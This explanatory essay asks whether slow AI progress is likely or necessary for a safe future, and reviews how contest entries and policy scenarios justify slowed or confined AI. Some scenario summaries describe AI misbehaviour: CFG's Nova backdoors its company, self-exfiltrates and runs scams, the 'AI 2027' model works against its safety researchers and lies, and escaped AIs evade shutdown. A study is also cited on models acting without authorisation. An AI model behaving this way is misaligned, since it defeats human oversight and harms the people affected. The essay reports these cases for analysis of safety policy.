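# Slow AI development: is it likely, is it required for a safe future, and how do scenario writers justify it?

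## What does it mean to say that AI develops slowly?

Slow AI development is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) will take decades to reach human ability, stop short of it, or advance only as fast as people choose to allow. Many hopeful stories about the future rest on this idea. Some writers expect progress to be slow. Others expect it to be fast but doubt that people could survive that, so they write about slow progress instead. Evidence that AI will develop slowly may not be evidence that people need it to, and vice versa. People also use "slow" for at least four different things, which need not occur together.

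### The basic terms

A narrow AI system is good at a limited range of tasks and cannot do most of what people can. Chess programs are the usual example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI more strictly, as AI that performs only one task or a few very similar ones, and contrasts it with "general-purpose" AI, which can perform a variety of tasks. The boundary between the two is unclear. The report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt that kind of model to many different jobs in biology.

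Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but definitions differ in how much they require. Bengio and colleagues require AI to match or exceed human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, measured across ten abilities such as reasoning and long-term memory. It leaves out the specialist knowledge that an economy depends on. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes several definitions of this kind, partly on the ground that human cognition was never general. Because definitions differ, two people whose dates for AGI are a decade apart may expect the same events and disagree only about when to call the result AGI.

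Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Much of the case for developing AI slowly is that alignment research needs time to catch up.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more ability out of the same compute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and that better methods provide very roughly another two- to sixfold gain. Because these gains multiply, a limit on chips alone would leave much of the growth in place.

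An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that makes better AI. If each advance makes the next one come sooner, decades of progress could happen in a few years.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is not developing slowly now. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that when an engineer asked the model to design an operating system, it directed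 more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. "Jagged" means superb at some tasks and weak at others that look easier. It is still unclear how far the mathematical ability carries over to tasks such as planning a wedding.

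### Four things that people call slow

**AGI arrives late.** A timeline is the date by which someone expects a given level of AI, so a person with long timelines expects AGI late. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. We can infer very little from a late start about how long takeoff will last. A commenter under the forum post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* gives an example. Suppose that adding compute is enough to reach superintelligence, but that this takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations of training, and that the first AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10³³. The largest training runs up to 2025 used a little over 10²⁶. If training compute grew fivefold a year and methods didn't improve, the transformative AI would arrive in about eleven years and superintelligence about nine months later.

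**Takeoff is gradual.** "Slow" is most misleading in this sense. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who popularised "slow takeoff", defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with something like 3 percent today. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* adds that a gradual takeoff may well finish earlier than a sudden one, because moderately useful AI systems speed up AI research along the way, whereas in a sudden takeoff they contribute little until near the end.

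Gradual change can also be fast. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson used a model to predict about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. Progress in this forecast is fast but has no sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

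A late arrival and a gradual takeoff may even work against each other. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that many at the company thought the safest combination was AGI soon and a slow takeoff after it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning. Delay can build up an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods, and whoever eventually uses it makes a large, sudden advance. Time is also more useful during takeoff than before it, because alignment researchers can then experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them. So, the argument goes, giving up some months now is worthwhile if it gains more months later. One commenter replies that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can choose only whether to hurry. That seems largely right, although a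 company that uses up an overhang early can somewhat influence the size of the later jump.

**AI stays narrow or levels off.** In this sense, "slow" describes how far AI gets, and progress up to that point may be fast. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then stayed at about 500 knots. Bengio and colleagues offer this as the historical parallel for a scenario, developed with the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), in which AI progress stalls before 2030.

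Limiting AI's abilities also doesn't stop society from changing. In "Hall of Mirrors", a prize-winning entry in a 2022 contest for hopeful futures, narrow AI remakes daily life while the world's one AGI is kept in quarantine. But its main author, Michael Vassar, uses "narrow" very broadly. In *Imagine*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the entry, he includes systems like GPT that are fairly good at most intellectual tasks. By the stricter definitions above, his narrow AI is general-purpose AI that falls short of AGI.

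**People may slow AI development on purpose.** A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of development. A pause is a temporary slowdown to zero, and a capability cap is a limit, fixed or rising by agreement, on how capable AI systems may become. In "AI 2040: Plan A", a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Such a policy would be pointless if the technology developed slowly on its own.

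Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, can lag behind all of this. According to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years of approval, installation and training before hospitals use it widely. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff* (2023) distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". Someone who predicts that AI will change the world slowly may mean only that diffusion will be slow, and may still agree with a forecast that puts AGI two years away.

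### A forecast, a condition and a recommendation

Whichever kind of slowness they mean, authors can forecast that AI will probably develop slowly, claim that slow development is a necessary condition for a safe future, or recommend that governments and companies slow AI down.

The forecast, the condition and the recommendation need different evidence. Data on compute, algorithms and investment are relevant to the forecast, as is the record of earlier technologies. They are not relevant to the condition, which is about what would happen in futures where AI develops quickly, including those that never occur. The recommendation also needs evidence that a slowdown is achievable and worth what people would lose by waiting.

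Some writers also combine these claims. Davidson forecasts fast development but recommends slowing it, giving a best guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence unless humanity chooses to go slower, and adding that it definitely should. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Vassar's best guess is that AGI will come more slowly than in his own story and that people will survive because of it. This combines the forecast with something close to the condition that a safe future requires slow development. The AI Futures Project calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", but maintains that it is plausible enough to aim for.

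A person can consistently accept the condition and reject the forecast, and would then expect a catastrophe unless somebody acts. A person can also accept the condition but oppose a particular slowdown, for instance because it would stop careful developers while careless ones continued.

### What "required" means

The claim that slow AI development is required for a safe future needs the most care, because "required" is a strong word. A necessary condition is one without which a thing does not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door, which nobody can open without the key, short of forcing it. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. The key is not sufficient, since the door may also be bolted on the inside.

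In terms of probability, slow development is

- necessary for a safe future if P(safe | fast) = 0;
- sufficient for one if P(safe | slow) = 1;
- a factor that improves the odds if P(safe | slow) > P(safe | fast).

A single believable route to a safe future with fast AI is enough to refute the claim that slow development is necessary. Refuting the claim that it is sufficient takes only one believable disaster with slow AI, and such disasters are easy to think of. Criminals can misuse a modest system, and thirty extra years do no good if nobody uses them to work on alignment. Neither counterexample refutes the third claim, which is much weaker but often enough to argue for slowing down. Even pessimists rarely claim strict necessity. Vassar treats slow development as necessary for practical purposes, but he leaves a small chance of surviving without it. He thinks it "extremely contrived" for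 AGI to develop even as fast as in his story and still leave people with more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival.

Slow AI could be unlikely, and neither necessary nor sufficient for a good future, yet still greatly improve the odds of one. As an example with invented numbers, take 1,000 possible futures, 100 with slow AI and 900 with fast AI, and suppose that half of the slow ones turn out well, against 5 percent of the fast ones. Slowness then makes a good outcome ten times as likely. It is not necessary, because 45 of the fast futures also turn out well, and it is far from sufficient, because half of the slow ones do not. Slow futures also make up 50 of the 95 good futures, although they are only a tenth of all futures.

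When a contest asks for good futures, as the Future of Life Institute's did, many entrants can write about slow AI even if none of them thinks it likely. The number of slow scenarios is therefore some evidence of what the entrants believe safety requires, but almost no evidence of how fast AI will develop.

A middle position between "necessary" and "helpful" is probably closest to what many advocates of a slowdown have in mind. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is at least an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient (an "INUS" condition). For example, a slowdown, a treaty that holds and successful alignment research might together be enough for a safe future. That combination would fail without the slowdown, but a different one, such as one that includes an easy alignment method, might succeed without it. Showing that a particular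 plan depends on delay therefore doesn't show that a safe future requires it.

The last mistake to avoid is assuming that slow AI development causes safety just because the two occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a reason *why* something is so from a reason for *thinking* that it is so. In its example, seminars tend to be good when a man called Lambert attends. His remarks may make them good, or he may just have a knack for picking good seminars, in which case bringing him to a dull one will not improve it. Similarly, slow development may make AI safer or may only be a sign that it is safe. Cautious, cooperative governments might slow AI down and also make it safe by other means, such as inspections and better security. Slowness would then be partly a sign of safety, and careless governments would gain much less from the same slowdown than a comparison of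 slow and fast futures suggests.

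## How do scenario writers explain slow or restricted AI?

Anyone who writes a scenario with slow AI has to decide what slows it down. Training data might run out, investors might lose interest, or governments might step in. The cause matters at least as much as the pace, because readers can act on some causes, for example by voting for a treaty, but not on others, such as a shortage of data. Some writers also restrict AI for reasons unrelated to their own beliefs, such as the rules of a contest or the needs of a government department that wants to test its plans.

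### A contest that ruled out late AGI

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* drew 144 teams in 2022, with 352 people from 44 countries, and produced 20 finalists. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff thought the media showed almost nothing but dystopias, and they wanted detailed, plausible and hopeful futures. The institute announced at least $100,000 in prizes, but the prizes it listed total at most $70,000, including $20,000 for the winner.

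Every entry had to be set in 2045, when AGI has existed for at least five years and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The rules also specified that the United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, that there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and that the future looks bright. Entrants had to supply a timeline, ideally with two events for every year from 2022 onwards, so it was hard to be vague about how the world got there.

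These rules exclude every future in which AGI arrives after 2040, so no entrant could argue that people would be safe because AGI was a century away. All the teams had to describe a world that had lived with AGI for five years and explain on the entry form how that world had kept AGI "safe and controlled". They had 250 words for this explanation, a quarter of the limit for each of two stories about daily life.

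The rules also hold AI back after AGI arrives. Five years later, the same countries are still the great powers, and AI is still spreading through the economy one sector at a time. Several people objected to the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and concluded that no plausible story could obey the rules. One of the organisers replied that they had wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting", and had kept the rest of the world familiar so as to change one thing at a time. The organiser noted that the forecasting site Metaculus then gave about a 20 percent chance of a takeoff longer than five years, but did not claim that such a world was the most likely one. All the entries share this calm after AGI because the organisers chose it for convenience, so it is not evidence of what the entrants expected.

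### "Hall of Mirrors"

"Hall of Mirrors" won one of the five third prizes. Most of its ideas came from Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of AI. He explained them in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast series about the eight main winners. His co-authors were Matija Franklin, a doctoral student in AI ethics, and Bryce Hidysmith, who wrote the entry's short stories and music. The host, Guillaume Riesen, thought that AI development was perhaps slower and more restricted in "Hall of Mirrors" than in any other winning entry, and asked whether the team considered that pace likely or necessary.

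Society still changes enormously. Narrow AI could in theory do every white-collar job, but people stay employed for political and personal reasons. Most spend their working days on office politics and recover with the help of AI therapists. The dollar collapses in the 2030s. Cryptocurrency hides people's wealth so well that kidnapping gangs keep some of the best records of it, and start-ups buy those records to find investors. Schools are nearly empty because children learn several times faster at home.

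In the scenario, people live in separate media bubbles and cannot agree on what is real. The largest bubble is Chinese and is devoted to respect for parents and other Confucian virtues. Life expectancy in China is well over 100. Vassar guesses that the second largest bubble is hundreds of millions of people stuck in pornographic virtual worlds. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he called all this fairly close to the best case, but he thought such a society was more than 70 percent likely to collapse well before 2045.

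In Vassar's scenario, the world's only AGI is Siren, which belongs to the AI company DeepMind. Siren composes music and has written books on a few carefully chosen topics. DeepMind screens everyone who comes near Siren and keeps monitoring them afterwards, even if they have only heard its music. Vassar justifies these restrictions by saying that the world would end almost immediately if Siren were allowed more than the tiniest effect on it. He meant the two short stories, one about producing a piece of Siren's music and the other about listening to one, to show how unstable the arrangement is. DeepMind releases the music because it reasonably assumes that music is not dangerous, but that assumption is less reliable when the composer is much cleverer than any listener. Vassar says that people will eventually need a more permanent solution.

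His definition of AGI is also far more demanding than most. He means a system that is better than any human at any task one can reasonably define, which is close to what others call superintelligence. His "narrow" systems are almost as good as well-regarded experts at most of the things that society measures and grades, but he insists that even combined they would not come near the full range of human abilities. Someone who defined AGI by test results might say that the people of "Hall of Mirrors" have had it for years, and that DeepMind has locked up something else.

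#### Why progress is slow in the story

Scenario writers explain slow or restricted AI through a combination of causes: computing is expensive, funding is poor because AI has become a partisan issue, few people have the necessary expertise, and some of the limits are deliberate policy.

Vassar's explanation is stranger. Most people cannot tell narrow AI from AGI, so there is almost no money for AGI, or work on it, outside DeepMind. Narrow systems are also good enough at steering people's attention and opinions that few would think of wanting anything more. If this is right, narrow AI protects the world from AGI without a treaty, by satisfying the demand for it. The idea is ingenious, but it depends on investors also being satisfied with narrow AI.

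#### Forecast or condition?

Riesen first asked Vassar whether a hopeful future with AGI requires protections as strict as Siren's. Vassar said that it definitely does, unless people can make thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress in 20 years. He found that idea laughable, but thought people might make that much progress within the century with the help of AI and other ways of enhancing the mind.

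Riesen then asked whether the causes of delay in the story were likely to slow AI in the real world. Vassar said yes, but without discussing any of the causes. He went straight on to his forecast that AGI would come late and that people would survive because of it. So strict confinement is his condition for a good future that contains AGI, and late AGI is his forecast. (Whether survival really takes that much philosophy is a separate matter.)

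He gave little support for the forecast. The closest he came to an argument was a remark about C-3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*. He had once thought it silly that a machine could come close to human performance and then stay there, superhuman in some ways and hopeless in others, but OpenAI's products had changed his mind. It now seemed to him that a basic C-3PO might appear and "be around for a long time" without drastic improvement.

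#### What has happened since

Vassar was unusually specific about what narrow AI could not do. In his story, only the AI Siren could do important original mathematics or make even the tiniest contribution to physics. The claim about mathematics has already proved false. According to Understanding AI, independent mathematicians have confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, and few pieces of original mathematics could be more important. Anthropic sells access to Claude rather than keeping it in quarantine.

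Either the ability to do original mathematics is a sign of AGI, in which case AGI has already been released and the world has not ended, or Vassar drew the line between narrow AI and AGI in the wrong place. The second reading fits his own definition better, since current models are still worse than people at some ordinary tasks. But it is a problem for any quarantine plan. The one in "Hall of Mirrors" works only if DeepMind can tell which system to lock up, and a supposedly clear sign of danger turned out to be something a commercial product could do.

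The economic causes have not held up well either. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic grew several-fold each year. Computing was expensive, but investors paid for it. AI has also become more political without losing its funding, and several American and Chinese companies are racing to build AGI rather than leaving it to DeepMind. In fairness, the contest deadline was in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. The interview took place after that release, though, and Vassar said then that his basic view had been fairly stable since GPT-3 came out in 2020.

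### How other entrants met the rules

"Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, took a second prize and is almost the reverse of "Hall of Mirrors". The three discussed it in the first episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*. In Wagner's summary, from a guide to the finalists, governments start to use prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. They also adopt liquid democracy, which lets citizens either vote on an issue themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust. These reforms, combined with AI research tools, lead to wiser decisions. Their economies grow faster, rivals copy them, and each reform makes the next easier to pass. Eventually these more capable governments recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan to develop superintelligence safely.

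The two entries disagree about institutions more than about AI, and this determines who holds AI back in each. In Vassar's "Hall of Mirrors", Western governments have withered and a company guards the AGI. That world is safe for as long as people do not understand AGI well enough to want it. In Wagner's "Peace Through Prophecy", people are safe because they understand AGI very well, and governments have become good enough to hold it back together.

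Other winners hardly used slowness. "To Light", the first-prize entry by Mako Yass, is about whether AI developers could agree on an inspection process that exposes dangers before release, according to the Future of Life Institute (2023). "Core Central", another second-prize entry, written by seven academics, makes one central AGI system the model of government for its whole world, as the Future of Life Institute describes it. Some entrants may not have realized there was anything to explain. Wagner found plenty of gloom in the finalists about large corporations and the climate, but little about alignment, which many contestants did not seem to know was difficult.

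In the comments under the Future of Life Institute's announcement, people who did know discussed at length how a plausible world could obey the rules. They came up with at least four ways.

**An entrant could call something weaker AGI.** The rules didn't define the term, so it could apply to AI that arrives several years before growth becomes explosive. One commenter applied this to a gradual takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. An eight-year doubling means average growth of about 9 percent a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and "AGI" means the AI of that moment, then four years of the slow doubling remain and the two-year doubling follows. That leaves more than six years before anything faster happens, and the rules require only five. A critic replied that even this takeoff would upset world politics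 far more than the rules allow, and that an eight-year doubling was implausible once AI had begun to improve itself.

**AGI stalls.** AGI might reach roughly human level and then not improve further with scale, so it raises growth without transforming anything. Wagner mentioned this possibility but thought AI was very unlikely to stop improving at such a convenient level.

**The story ends before the disaster.** The world of 2045 might look splendid because the disaster doesn't come until 2050. Wagner thought this quite likely as a forecast, but he expected the judges to mark it down for not being aspirational.

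**People ask for slow progress.** Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at the AI Futures Project, suggested a world in which an aligned AGI has already invented everything, and people have asked it to release the inventions gradually so as not to shock them. Wagner offered a version in which the owner of an aligned superintelligence orders 15 percent economic growth a year for 30 years, which is slow only in relative terms, since it would make the world economy about 66 times larger. In a world like this, progress is slow because people are already safe, so the slow pace does not contribute to their safety, and an entry of this kind would not tell a reader how to solve alignment.

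Kokotajlo also worried that entrants would put things nobody controls, such as the speed of takeoff, on "easy mode". Wagner admitted to a milder version of this, in that his story made it sound effortless for governments to adopt prediction markets, when it was a long shot that would take many people a lot of work.

### Scenarios for policymakers

Governments also use scenarios to test how a policy would fare in several different futures, and they need at least one in which AI falls short of expectations. A slow scenario can therefore be worth writing even if nobody involved expects it to happen.

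#### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, finished five scenarios in April 2025, each with two endings. CFG says its team started with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and cut them to nine that were reasonably independent. One was whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, would sign a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models. The team treated each factor as either happening or not, which gives 512 combinations. It threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and revised the drafts with a panel of 20 experts.

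CFG considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it. It also left out some futures it thought plausible, in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because these scenarios would be less useful to policymakers. A scenario's inclusion therefore shows that CFG found it worth preparing for, but is very weak evidence of how likely it is.

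In "Plateau", the slowest scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*, AI companies run out of good text to train on. Artificial data is costly and doesn't help much. The companies turn to training by trial and error, in which a program called a verifier checks the answers. But each subject needs its own verifier, and the models learn to exploit its flaws. Meanwhile, a trade war makes American data centres more expensive, a recession looms, and investors lose interest. In early 2027 the leading company, which CFG calls FrontierAI, bets on one last training run, with five times the compute of any public model so far.

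The two endings depend on that run. In "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. Shares in AI companies collapse, and cheap, useful, unspectacular AI spreads through daily life, with time for people to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A second company publishes a comparable model with safeguards against misuse, and by December 2027 a group of researchers has broken them. Criminals use the uncensored versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. This ending illustrates how slow progress can fail to keep people safe, since its AI is nowhere near superintelligence.

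In "Diplomacy", CFG assumes that progress is fast at first, with AI speeding up its own development and alignment falling behind. An accident then changes the politics. FrontierAI's model Nova has secretly left itself a way into the company's systems. When a user tells it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency, Nova decides that it could do this better outside the company's control. It copies itself to rented servers and runs scams that bring in about $140,000 before the company and the US military shut it down. The sum is tiny, but the public is badly frightened. Governments hold a summit and fund alignment research, and then development resumes.

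A real restriction comes only in 2029, after a cautious company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release and asks for a ban. The American and Chinese presidents agree to keep more capable models from the public and to ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, but they will not stop research in their own countries.

The scenario again has two endings from this point. In "Licensed utopia" researchers discover how to detect deception inside a model, and within six months they can reliably prevent it. A treaty then lets licensed companies develop AI up to a capability cap, which the member states review every year and can raise by a large majority. In "Unstable pause" the same agreement between the two presidents does harm. Outside researchers cannot study the models that most need studying, because nobody may release them. The newest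 models have also stopped reasoning in readable text. Alignment falls further behind, inspectors cannot rule out secret chips, and in 2031 both governments start "pilot" projects that are really a race. The main difference between the endings is whether alignment research succeeds while the restriction lasts.

In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, and general-purpose agents still lose their way in long tasks. That timeline is already out of date. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50 percent success rate rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours by February 2026. CFG never offered the scenario as a prediction, so this does not count against its judgement, but anyone planning for a plateau now needs to assume that it will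 come later and at a higher level of capability.

#### The UK Government Office for Science

Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published such a scenario in June 2026. It had built an earlier set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Five major uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones and had the experts vote on a shortlist of 13. For the new edition, it kept the method, split one uncertainty in two and rewrote the scenarios. Like CFG, it gives no probabilities. It also leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios.

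AI progress slows after 2028 in two of the five scenarios, for different reasons. In "Open Frontier" a conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips. In "Slow Burn" developers run short of compute and of good data about specialised work, and current designs reach their limits. The market for AI companies falls in 2028. Populist parties campaign against AI, and many organisations are reluctant to give it much freedom. This hostility mostly keeps people from using AI that already exists, whereas in "Hall of Mirrors" hostility deprives researchers of money.

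The Government Office for Science scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, and in both, chips are scarce and progress is slow. But "Slow Burn" scores 4 for security, with defenders generally keeping up with attackers, while "Open Frontier" scores only 2. In "Open Frontier", the best freely available models are nearly as good as the private ones, attackers usually win, and AI systems that have escaped their operators gather resources and evade shutdown. The Office evidently thinks that who can get hold of AI matters a great deal to safety, even when its abilities stay the same. This is an expert judgement, not a measurement, but it comes from people with no stake in the debate about pauses.

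They also warn that slow progress may lead institutions to relax, so a later breakthrough could take them by surprise. In their view, slow progress also makes China more likely to overtake the United States.

"Slow" AI progress has meanwhile come to mean much faster progress than it once did. A capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially better than the AI of June 2026. In "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and matches a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks, but remains poor at producing new insights. That limit looked doubtful about five months later, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a 2026 government document, "AI progress slows" therefore describes AI more capable than much of what the entrants of 2022 would have called transformative.

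### The slowdown in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has the shortest slowdown. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research. Late in 2027, the company's safety researchers find evidence that its newest model is working against them, and somebody leaks the evidence to the press. The story then splits. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going for fear of losing its lead over China, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

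In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the channel through which copies of the model share their thoughts, which lets it catch the model lying. It shuts that model down, returns to an older one, and trains replacements that have to reason in readable text. The US government transfers the computing power of OpenBrain's American rivals to OpenBrain so that the country keeps its lead despite the delay. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, this time aligned with its makers, and the US and Chinese governments reach a deal.

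The delay lasts only months. It succeeds because the leak comes in time, OpenBrain is far enough ahead to pause, and a few months are enough to fix alignment. If alignment took five years, the same slowdown would fail. The writers did not recommend this course. They said they disagreed with many of the decisions in it and that its technical assumptions were optimistic. They instead recommend the much longer delay in "AI 2040: Plan A".

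These scenarios are not independent of one another. Kokotajlo argued about the rules of the 2022 contest, later co-wrote "AI 2027", and sat on the expert panel for CFG's scenarios with his colleague Eli Lifland. CFG also names "AI 2027" as a source for its compute estimates and an earlier vignette by Kokotajlo as an inspiration. It used the British government's first set of scenarios to support its choice of method. So when several scenarios include an accident that alerts governments to the danger, they may be repeating one idea rather than independently confirming it.

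### Six explanations and what they need

The table lists the six most common explanations. A technical plateau or high costs could slow AI without anybody intending it. Treaties and confinement require a deliberate decision, which writers mostly explain with an accident. Political hostility can slow AI with or without such a decision. The table leaves out building only specialised tools, as in the Foresight Institute's Tool AI pathway, because that limits the kind of AI more than its pace.

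| What holds AI back | What has to be true | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | More compute and data stop bringing large gains, nobody finds a better method, and AI stalls before it becomes dangerous. | CFG in "Plateau"; the Government Office for Science in "Slow Burn" |
| Cost | Investors stop paying for larger models, or chips become scarce, and cheaper methods do not make up the difference. | Vassar in "Hall of Mirrors"; CFG in "Plateau"; the Government Office for Science in "Open Frontier", through a conflict |
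| Politics | Public hostility reduces research as well as use, and no rival country takes over the work. | Vassar in "Hall of Mirrors"; the Government Office for Science in "Slow Burn", where it mainly reduces use |
| Accident | Something goes wrong that is bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from, and it happens before AI is too capable to stop. | CFG in "Diplomacy"; the AI Futures Project in the "slowdown" ending of "AI 2027", where leaked evidence does the same work |
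| Treaty | Rival governments prefer a shared limit to a race, each can check that the other complies, and researchers solve alignment while the treaty lasts. | CFG in "Licensed utopia"; Wagner and his co-authors in "Peace Through Prophecy"; the AI Futures Project in "Plan A" |
| Confinement | The developer recognises a dangerous system in time, nothing harmful gets out with its products, and nobody else builds one without a quarantine. | Vassar in "Hall of Mirrors"; CFG in "Unstable pause", where governments keep the best models in isolated data centres |

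## Is slow progress likely if nobody chooses it?

AI could develop slowly without a treaty, an accident or a quarantine. The best-known case for expecting this is "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades even if research keeps advancing quickly.

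### Why the effects could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention, application and adoption run at different speeds. Researchers can invent a method, such as the large language model, and improve it within months. Companies need longer to build a product reliable enough to sell, and their customers need longer still, since they usually have to reorganise their work before the product is much use. Factory electrification is the main precedent. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came some 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned whole factories around electric power.

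Unreliability slows adoption further, and average test scores tend to hide it. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a 2026 study by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, in which GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity safety violations on 6 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 percent. The violations included acting without authorisation and failing to protect personal data. The study used only two benchmarks, but few employers would tolerate those rates in an employee. People can also be slow to use tools that are already available to them. In a 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

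Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, made the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. In 2016 he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes an interview in which he gives two reasons why they didn't. Cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and he had modelled the whole profession on one former student, who disliked people and did nothing but interpret images. American regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, so Hinton was roughly right about that task but wrong about the job as a whole.

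Narayanan and Kapoor have since limited their claim. In November 2025 they published an article with several "AI 2027" writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is close. But their historical evidence is about how slowly people adopt new tools, and it doesn't show when researchers will build a machine that hardly depends on people adopting it.

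### Weak links

Economists have a more exact argument for slow effects. Charles Jones of Stanford treats production as a chain of tasks in which the slowest, the "weak links", limit the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 90 of them on tasks that AI can do and 10 on tasks that it can't. If AI does its share *s* times as fast as people, the project takes 90/*s* + 10 hours, and

speed-up = 100 / (90/*s* + 10).

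AI that works ten times as fast as people makes the project 5.3 times as fast. A hundredfold speedup makes it 9.2 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI makes it 10 times as fast, because the last 10 of its 100 hours are not sped up. By the same arithmetic, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent in an economy that devotes 2 percent of its effort to writing software.

This is a good reason to doubt that brilliant AI mathematicians will soon double anyone's income, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year. The maximum speed-up also rises as AI takes over more tasks, to 20 times at 95 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. People often find a way around a slow step, as engineers do when they replace some crash tests with simulations. In other cases, the actual speed-up is lower than the maximum.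 If a regulator who was already fully booked must do the last 10 hours of work, no more projects get finished than before.

In AI research, the most likely weak links are chips, electricity and experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in 2025, with less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would have required computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which an analyst at the research group Epoch AI called unrealistic. Even a release every three years would have required roughly fivefold growth each year.

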